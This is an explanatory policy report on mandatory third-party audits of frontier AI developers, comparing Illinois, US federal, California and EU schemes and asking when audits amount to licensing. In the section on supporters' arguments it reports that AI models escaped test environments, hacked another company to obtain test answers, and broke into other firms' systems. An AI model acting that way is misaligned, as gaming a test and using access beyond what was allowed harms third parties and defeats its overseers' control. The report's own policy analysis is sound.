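# Mandatory third-party audits of AI systems and the risk that they become government licensing

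## What an audit is, what a license is, and how one could become the other

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks an AI developer's claims, practices or systems against stated criteria. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bills in Congress and California would go further. Some critics expect these requirements to become a licensing regime, in which a developer would need a public authority's permission before building or releasing a model. Some supporters want audits because they see them as the best hope of avoiding such a regime.

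The two camps disagree about facts and forecasts, but part of their disagreement comes from using terms loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise.

### Tests, audits, certificates and licenses

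An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a car crash test, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier and records the forces on a dummy, but someone else has to decide what forces are acceptable. An AI evaluator might likewise give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes.

An auditor starts with claims made by someone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide for investors, *All About Auditors* (2002), describes an independent accountant who examines financial statements prepared by a company's managers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to information that the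 company keeps private. Besides test results, the auditor may want records of computing use, board minutes and interviews with staff.

Trust in an audit's conclusion should depend on how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four assurance levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that could rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level.

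Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that this definition combines two different jobs. One is generating facts, as when METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model for dangerous capabilities. The other is analyzing evidence, as when METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. The jobs require different skills, and Buck suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts that matter. The distinction matters when drafting a law because a developer could satisfy a bare duty to "undergo an audit" with either kind of work.

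Certification adds a step to testing or auditing, in which an independent body declares in writing that something meets a requirement. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, give the example of Energy Star, a voluntary federal program in which independent bodies certify the energy-saving products that carry its label. When the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration. Carnahan and Phelps say such declarations suit cases where little would go wrong if the product fell short, or where penalties and recalls can deal with products that don't meet the requirement.

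Conformity assessment means the whole process, from gathering evidence to issuing the statement. In EU law, it means only the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. According to Brundage and colleagues, manufacturers may declare conformity themselves based on tests, but for high-risk products a notified body (a private organization that a member state designates) must review the design and run its own tests.

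A license is permission. Drug approval is a license because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a new drug and decides whether sales may begin. The drug company runs the tests and sends in the results, as the FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains, so a licensing regime can exist without an outside auditor.

### Three questions that separate an audit duty from a license

The name on the document settles little. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how US federal agencies make decisions, "license" covers an agency's permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". An agency's certificate can therefore be a license in law. A private auditor's certificate might fall outside those words and still decide whether a product reaches the market. It is safer to look at what a rule does, and three questions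 are enough for that:

1. Does the check come before release or after it?
2. What follows from a bad result: publication, a fine, or a ban?
3. Who sets the standard, and with how much discretion?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes licensing from ordinary enforcement by timing. In ordinary enforcement, a supervisor punishes a breach after it happens, while licensing is meant to prevent breaches.

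The consequence of a bad audit result determines who makes the final decision on release. If the auditor's report is only published, the developer and its customers decide. A fine makes a bad decision more expensive, but the developer still makes it. A ban takes the decision away from the developer, although a ban after release is closer to a recall, since a regulator can recall a faulty kettle without having licensed kettles.

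An auditor might judge a developer against the developer's own policy, industry custom, a statute or an agency's rule. Brundage and colleagues treat auditing as independent of standard-setting, so an auditor can work with any of these. Auditors' discretion also varies widely. Whether a developer published a safety framework, the document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, is a yes-or-no question. But an auditor who must decide whether a model is "acceptably safe" can refuse to approve it for reasons the developer could not have foreseen.

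A public authority can also control an approval that it doesn't issue itself. Radio transmitters sold in the United States need a certificate from a private body. Carnahan and Phelps recount that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves these bodies, sets rules for how they re-check products and receives a yearly report from each. A manufacturer may therefore never deal with the FCC directly, even though its certifier has to follow the FCC's rules.

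A mandatory audit becomes a license when a developer must pass it before releasing a system and a public authority controls who passes, either directly or by controlling the auditors. Public control of auditors is not enough by itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for the firms that audit US public companies and, according to its *Investor Bulletin*, also registers, inspects and disciplines them, but a company that receives a bad audit report can still keep operating.

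Two hypothetical laws illustrate the definition. Under the first, a large developer hires an outside auditor once a year to check whether it followed its own published safety framework, and then publishes a summary. A bad report would embarrass the developer, and might lead to a fine if it had made false statements. This law is nowhere near a license, because the developer wrote the standard and can launch models without waiting for the auditor. It might release five between one audit and the next.

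Under the second, each release is illegal unless an auditor from a state-approved list has first certified that the model meets the state's safety standard. This is a license even if no state official ever examines the model, because the state controls both the standard and the list of auditors. The radio rules work in much the same way.

A legislature could turn the first law into the second through a series of amendments. It could start by moving the yearly audit to the weeks before each launch, while still requiring only publication. The developer may then have to wait for the report, but it can release the model even if the report is damning. The legislature could next make a pass compulsory, while letting the developer choose any auditor and keep its own framework as the standard. Each release would then need a private auditor's approval. Once the state decides who may act as auditor,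 and can strike off those who pass models it dislikes, it controls that approval.

The resulting license is more or less restrictive depending on how much discretion the rules leave. It could be close to a formality if the criteria are fixed and there are many approved auditors, but a vague standard and few approved auditors could make it amount to a veto.

An audit requirement could also become a licensing requirement without any amendment to the law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing and that insurance coverage for AI risks become clearer, so that developers have commercial reasons to undergo audits. If enough customers, insurers and agencies refused to deal with unaudited models, a developer might in practice be unable to release one, even though no law required permission. This is usually called de facto licensing. The question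 about consequences therefore has to cover how buyers and insurers respond to a bad result as well as what the statute prescribes.

### Auditing a model, a company or what a system produces

What is being audited affects all three answers. A model auditor tests one piece of software, checking, for example, whether it helps with weapons or whether its safeguards hold. Such an audit is naturally tied to a launch, because that is when there is a new model to test.

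An auditor of a company examines its security against theft, how its managers make safety decisions, and what it does with models it has not released. Brundage and colleagues favor this wider scope, arguing that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without being released. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests a single component and draws conclusions about the whole. Company audits suit a yearly schedule, so they are less closely tied to any one release. They could still become a form of licensing, because a government can license an entity as well as an activity, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. Banks in the EU, for example, need authorization as institutions, and supervisors can revoke it.

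The third thing an audit can examine is what a system produces once people use it. Bogen contrasts checking that a company has a risk management process with showing that a system's outputs have crossed a threshold, such as a gap in outcomes between groups. Officials can attach consequences more easily to a test that is narrow and measurable, and Bogen lists "gating market access" among the uses of specific tests. An output audit usually looks back at a system already in use. But if a law made a good score a condition of release, officials would be deciding in advance what a system may say, which raises problems that inspecting a company's security and records does not.

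### From licensing to transparency to audits, 2023–2026

Licensing came first in the American debate. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly advocated licenses for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, also called for a licensing regime. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave the idea its fullest treatment that year. They described increasingly strict measures: voluntary standards and certification, then a supervisor with power to punish violations, and finally a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They thought a development license was worth considering because thieves could steal a model before its launch and because companies use models internally long before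 the public sees them. They did not want licenses for the systems of the day, only for activities where there was evidence of large-scale danger and other approaches looked inadequate. Their scheme already included audits as one way for regulators to learn what developers were doing.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief of November 2023, warned that AI licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear pre-market standards, which could take years to set up, and that it might entrench a few rich companies. It also said that many of the same worries applied to audits. *Certified Safe* (2024) still urged serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, though it listed much groundwork that had to come first. But politics was moving the other way. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers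 to be able to shut down their models and would also have placed duties on auditors.

Two disclosure laws signed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By CSIS's account, the first version of RAISE also required outside audits, but the requirement was removed after fierce opposition, while California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July and removed it before the final text. SB 53 still requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by making outside evaluation the default, but signatories can skip it if the model resembles one already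 judged safe or if no qualified evaluator is available.

Audits returned to the policy debate in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues, including Anderljung, published a proposal that relied on private auditors, partly to avoid depending on government for expertise and speed. The state would still have a role, since a new body with government-approved standards could revoke auditors' accreditation. Illinois kept the audit duty that California and New York had dropped. By September, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) was describing "a growing chorus" of policymakers, companies and advocates in favor of independent assessment. Washington still avoided the language of official permission. As a Hoover Institution paper notes, a June executive order on voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory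 licensing. That same month, however, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

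## What audit laws and bills require

The audit laws and bills differ in what the auditor checks, who may act as auditor and what happens after a bad report. Two federal texts from the summer of 2026 use the word "license" often, but they require the auditor to have one, not the developer. The EU has several audit schemes, most of which do not target frontier models.

### Illinois: a yearly audit against the developer's own framework

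The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act does not require the auditor to test any model, although the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert misleadingly files it under "testing requirement" in *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to its last section. Developers must report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers from that date, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the 2027 date for the act, while Cooley gives January 1, 2028, which is right for the audits.

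Large frontier developers must hire a third party once a year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company that newly qualifies gets 90 days' grace. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. But the developer decides what to say on each topic, so a company that set a lax threshold and kept to it could pass the audit.

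The framework concerns only catastrophic risk, so an auditor has no mandate to look into political bias, for instance. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

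Illinois keeps no list of approved auditors. The auditor must be competent, which includes having worked with people who know frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not tie the fee to its result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase with a settled meaning in accounting but not yet in frontier AI.

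The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and forbid copies. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or hands-on use of the models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but the developer could reply that neither is a "material".

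The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must justify them. Officials who ask to see the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

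A bad report carries no penalty of its own, but the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, makes false statements about it or skips the audit, and the auditor's findings would be obvious evidence. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The act does not authorize a court or agency to stop a release because of an audit.

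From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and a developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is registration, and the act gives the agency no safety grounds for turning a developer away. At present, a developer with a terrible audit report can file and keep operating, though a later legislature could add conditions.

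The act also lets the agency designate federal rules that require substantially equivalent incident reports and outside audits, and a developer may then comply with those rules instead. In the meantime, Davis Wright Tremaine regards the California, New York and Illinois laws together as a de facto national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states.

### The June 2026 federal draft: licensed auditors who judge adequacy

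On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office invited feedback before any formal introduction. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long, and the House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours.

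The draft covers the same class of company as Illinois does, judging by the revenue threshold in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The IVO would audit the developer twice a year, and CAISI's director could demand extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

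Each IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the law and its own framework, much as in Illinois. It would also judge whether the framework, and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards, were good enough to achieve "acceptable levels" of mitigation of catastrophic risks. A developer that followed a lax framework could therefore fail here, even though it would pass in Illinois.

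The government would have strong control over the standard. A would-be IVO must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, and the director may license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it checks reach acceptable levels. The director must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified fall short. An auditor therefore puts its business at risk if it passes models too easily, and the draft has no matching penalty for being too strict. However, developers choose their IVO, so a strict one may lose customers. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue regulations that set thresholds and methods for developers' own risk assessments.

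IVOs would get broader access than Illinois auditors, since the draft lists personnel, records and systems as well as materials. The public would learn less than in Illinois, because audit reports would go to CAISI, which would publish only aggregate findings, and the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that went 30 days without an IVO could owe $30 million. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also contrasts these fines with state laws, which cap total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million.

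These fines are for breaches of duty, such as refusing access, failing to file a follow-up report or breaking one's own framework. An IVO's finding that a framework is inadequate doesn't trigger a fine. The developer must report what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If a developer's failure to comply poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days. The attorney general can seek an injunction to enforce the law, but the audit provisions don't authorize keeping a model off the market for failing an audit.

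CAISI's rules must include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action". A director who read that phrase broadly might try to turn an auditor's recommendations into orders without going back to Congress. The audit provisions and the draft's ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models would both lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

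### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the audit rules as a separate bill, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the June draft. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) assigns the IVO's two jobs to different auditors.

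The bill also redefines "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be exempt from the Illinois audit but subject to this one. A "very large" frontier developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. The government may raise these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them.

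Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks. The wording follows the Illinois act almost clause for clause, and the auditor would not need a license. The main improvement for the auditor is access to personnel and systems.

Very large developers would need both this yearly audit and a licensed IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it saw fit. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has $200 billion in anticipated benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. An IVO that simply multiplies probability by size would put the risk at $10 billion and find the safeguards adequate. Another might refuse to trade productivity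 against deaths at that rate. The bill has no rule for converting one into the other, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

Several other changes affect who controls the standard:

- An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI's director, would license the IVOs.
- The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, so even the unlicensed yearly auditor would be checking a document that the government had partly shaped.
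- An IVO could keep its license after a model fell short if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. The June draft had no such defense, which gave IVOs a stronger reason to avoid association with any risky model.

The bill would require more disclosure than the draft. Developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of both kinds of report within 30 days. To allow for a possible shortage of auditors, the bill would start the duty to retain an IVO a year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. Developers would not have to hold back models if no IVO exists.

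Fines for violations stay at up to $1 million a day. The bill also copies the Illinois registration duty, with a fine of $10,000 a day for a developer that operates without a current filing. But it drops the three-year expiry date. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over transparency, outside audits or incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. This includes any duty to obtain "other approval" before releasing a model, so the bill would block state licensing on these grounds as well as state audits. It's unclear whether the word "new" would spare the Illinois act, which is already law.

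The largest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO would have to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that the model falls short in a way that poses such a risk. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, however small.

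The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed repeatedly with new findings. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

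This is still not a license, because a developer may release a model unless and until the Secretary objects. How closely it resembles one depends on how officials read "imminent", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, a Secretary might claim the test is met whenever the risk exists, even if no disaster is near. However, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

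The bill's prospects are uncertain. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

### California's embedded auditors

Virginia has passed a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), but according to DLA Piper it imposes no duties and only directs officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work. A California bill from December 2026 would place auditors inside AI companies.

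A visiting auditor reconstructs decisions from documents, perhaps months afterwards, while an auditor based at the company could watch a safety team argue over a worrying test result in the week before a launch. US bank regulators similarly keep examiners on site at the largest banks, but those examiners are public officials with a supervisor's powers. Working on site would give an AI auditor better information, but it would not by itself give the auditor power to block a launch.

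### The EU: mostly self-assessment, with some compulsory certificates

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they can be sold. The act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For seven of them, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system, draw up the technical documents and declare that it conforms, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not need an outside auditor. Cooley compares the act with the Illinois audits as part of the same movement toward outside verification, but the comparison holds for only a minority of systems.

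Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, are the exception on the list. A provider can still assess its own system if it fully applies official technical standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If those standards don't exist, or the provider doesn't fully apply them, it needs a certificate from a notified body. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place, which is the closest the act comes to a government license.

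A second group of high-risk systems is AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. These systems follow the product's existing procedure, which involves a notified body if the product's rules require one. A provider that needs a certificate can't legally sell the system without one, and waiting for a notified body can delay a launch.

The notified body's review goes deeper than the Illinois audit. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, has access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests. If other means fail, it can ask for the model itself. Certificates last at most four years for systems on the act's list and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

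The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. After delays in writing the technical standards, the EU moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

Vietnam's AI law, as written, goes further than the EU's. According to Cooley, it requires conformity assessment, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

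### Evaluators under the EU's code and auditors of platforms

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the class that includes frontier models. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act doesn't require an outside audit. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, among other ways, and the code calls for qualified independent evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, to test the model.

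An evaluator is qualified if it has expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect commercial secrets. A signatory that relies on the exception for a lack of qualified evaluators must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The signatory makes that decision itself and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, but needs no approval before launch. If a provider breaks the law, the European Commission can afterwards fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

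The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms rather than AI models, but its audits resemble those in Illinois more closely than anything in the AI Act does. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they have met their duties under the act, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, and whether they have followed any codes of conduct they joined.

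Its rules on auditors are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to do so for 12 months after it, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gets access to all relevant data and premises and can question staff.

The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, with confidential parts removed. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying rules, but a negative opinion doesn't oblige the platform to close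 or suspend a service.

### Where release depends on a pass

The table compares the schemes on the questions that distinguish an audit requirement from a license. A dash for the California bill means that placing auditors inside a company doesn't settle that question.

| Instrument | When the check comes | What a bad result can lead to | Who controls the standard | Does release depend on an outside pass? |
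|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly, from 2028 | Publication; fines if the developer broke the law or its own framework | Developer, within topics set by statute | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Twice a year, plus extra audits on demand | Report to CAISI; daily fines or an injunction for legal breaches | Developer and IVO, with CAISI approving the IVO's methods | No |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yearly | Publication; daily fines or an injunction for legal breaches | Developer, above a federal minimum | No |
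| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | At least every six months | Publication; referral to the Secretary, who can suspend the model | IVO, using a statutory test and methods the government has approved | No, but the Secretary can stop it |
| California bill | While work is under way | — | — | — |
| EU high-risk systems, self-assessed | Before sale | Provider may not declare conformity | EU law and technical standards | No |
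| EU high-risk systems, notified body | Before sale, then periodic checks | No certificate, so no lawful sale | EU law and technical standards | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly before release | Developer must weigh the result; Commission can act on legal breaches | Developer, within the code | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly | Publication and a duty to respond; fines for legal breaches | EU law | No |

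Only the notified-body route requires a system to pass an outside assessment before release, and it covers biometric systems and regulated products, not frontier models as such. Among the American laws and bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to licensing. It would let the government control who may assess the largest developers and stop a model that alarms officials. It would not require developers to wait for a favorable assessment before release, but Congress could add that requirement in a single sentence.

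## The case for audits as the alternative to licensing

People who favor audits over licensing think AI developers can't be left to check themselves, but officials shouldn't have to approve each model. Some want auditors to check whether developers keep their published safety promises. Others want a market of government-authorized private verifiers whose certificates bring developers legal or commercial advantages. The two groups overlap. Dean Ball, the best-known advocate of a verifier market, helped write the audit proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such a market to legislators, helps fund Brundage's institute, AVERI.

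### Checking promises that outsiders can't check

Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, left in 2024 and launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote AI audits, though not to perform them. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules".

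Publishing those rules helps only up to a point, because outsiders can't see whether a company follows them. Brundage and colleagues argue that much of the evidence should stay confidential. A full account of a model's safeguards, for instance, would help anyone trying to break them. Some dangerous models may never be released, so outsiders can't test them. An auditor who has promised confidentiality could examine the evidence and the unreleased models, and publish only the conclusions. The developer's staff could examine them too, but their employer wants to launch, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early.

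Supporters of audits gained concrete examples in July 2026. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, recount that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three other companies months before, after a contractor mistakenly put a test environment online. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public knows about these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them.

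A duty to report incidents would not have been enough in Anthropic's case, because the company had not noticed the break-ins it would have had to report. An auditor who sampled the records might have found them, though an annual audit might have found them months late.

Backers of the Illinois act make a milder version of the argument. In an announcement by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition said the act "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it was "not about stopping innovation". Trade groups had called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) answers that everyone has until 2028 to prepare and that the audit is modest. An auditor doesn't need to know how safe a model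 should be to check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

Brundage and colleagues want nearly every leading developer to take part. Otherwise a careful company would pay for audits while a careless rival made the same safety claims without them. They would leave the work mainly to private auditors, partly to limit the concentration of power in a government that already regulates, enforces the law and runs national security. They still want public oversight of the auditors, because they think a purely private system would be inadequate.

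### A certificate in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary audits in exchange for legal protection. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose one of them, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. While the developer held a certificate, a "safe harbor" would prevent people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models from suing it in tort, the branch of law under which victims claim compensation for injury or damage.

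Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud thousands of pensioners. Under present law, the victims could try to sue the developer for negligence. If the developer held a certificate, the victims could sue only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbor would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as harm caused by a model that escaped during testing, and civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply.

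Ball thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards for AI. Victims of fraud can't sue the phone company whose network the fraudster used, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as phone networks. He also expects lawyers to pursue whoever has the most money. If a Chinese start-up built a badly protected AI agent on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. A jury with no expertise might then set the industry's first real safety standard.

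Under this bargain, if the criminal is penniless or abroad, the pensioners may recover nothing even though the developer was careless. To soften the protection, Ball suggests that legislators could limit it to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage, or merely presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Only the presumption would help victims of an ordinary fraud, because their losses would fall below the limit and the developer would still be protected.

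Competition among verifiers could lead developers to pick the most lenient one. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent verifier's license, and all its clients would lose their safe harbor at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known for passing careless developers. The commission would have few other powers and no broad authority to write rules.

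Ball took much of this from "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which requires a company to have a private regulator but lets it choose which one. Ball made the whole system optional. Fathom did the same at first, in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* (2025), which calls the verifiers IVOs. Fathom would have government set the safety outcomes and let the IVOs work out how to measure them. It rejected licensing regimes as "too static and inflexible" for AI.

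No US state has given AI companies full protection from liability in exchange for passing an audit. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, California's SB 813 would have offered protection from tort claims, but it failed in the legislature. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

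Governments and insurers could also reward certified developers. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball suggested that governments might buy only from certified companies. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers need a trusted outside judgment before they can cover catastrophic AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* likewise recommends that governments license IVOs. But a generous safe harbor would undercut insurance to some extent, because a developer that nobody can sue over misuse has less need for liability insurance, and insurers would then have less reason to check what it does.

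### Why regulate the company and not the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes the fullest argument for regulating companies rather than models. Many AI rules select models by the amount of computing used to train them, which the paper argues is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. The computing is also hard to count, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include, for example, failed training runs or generating artificial training data. A law that instead applied only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

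Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might also own a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. An evaluator who tested each separately could miss what they might do together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so officials can sensibly approve the product itself. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so supervisors watch the bank. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI. In Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that models may soon change by the hour as they learn, or differ for each user, leaving no fixed product to approve.

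The choice matters for licensing because a yearly review of a company doesn't delay any particular release. But it doesn't rule out licensing, since Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with anything from disclosure rules to the operating licenses and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They also accept that it could miss dangerous models from smaller firms.

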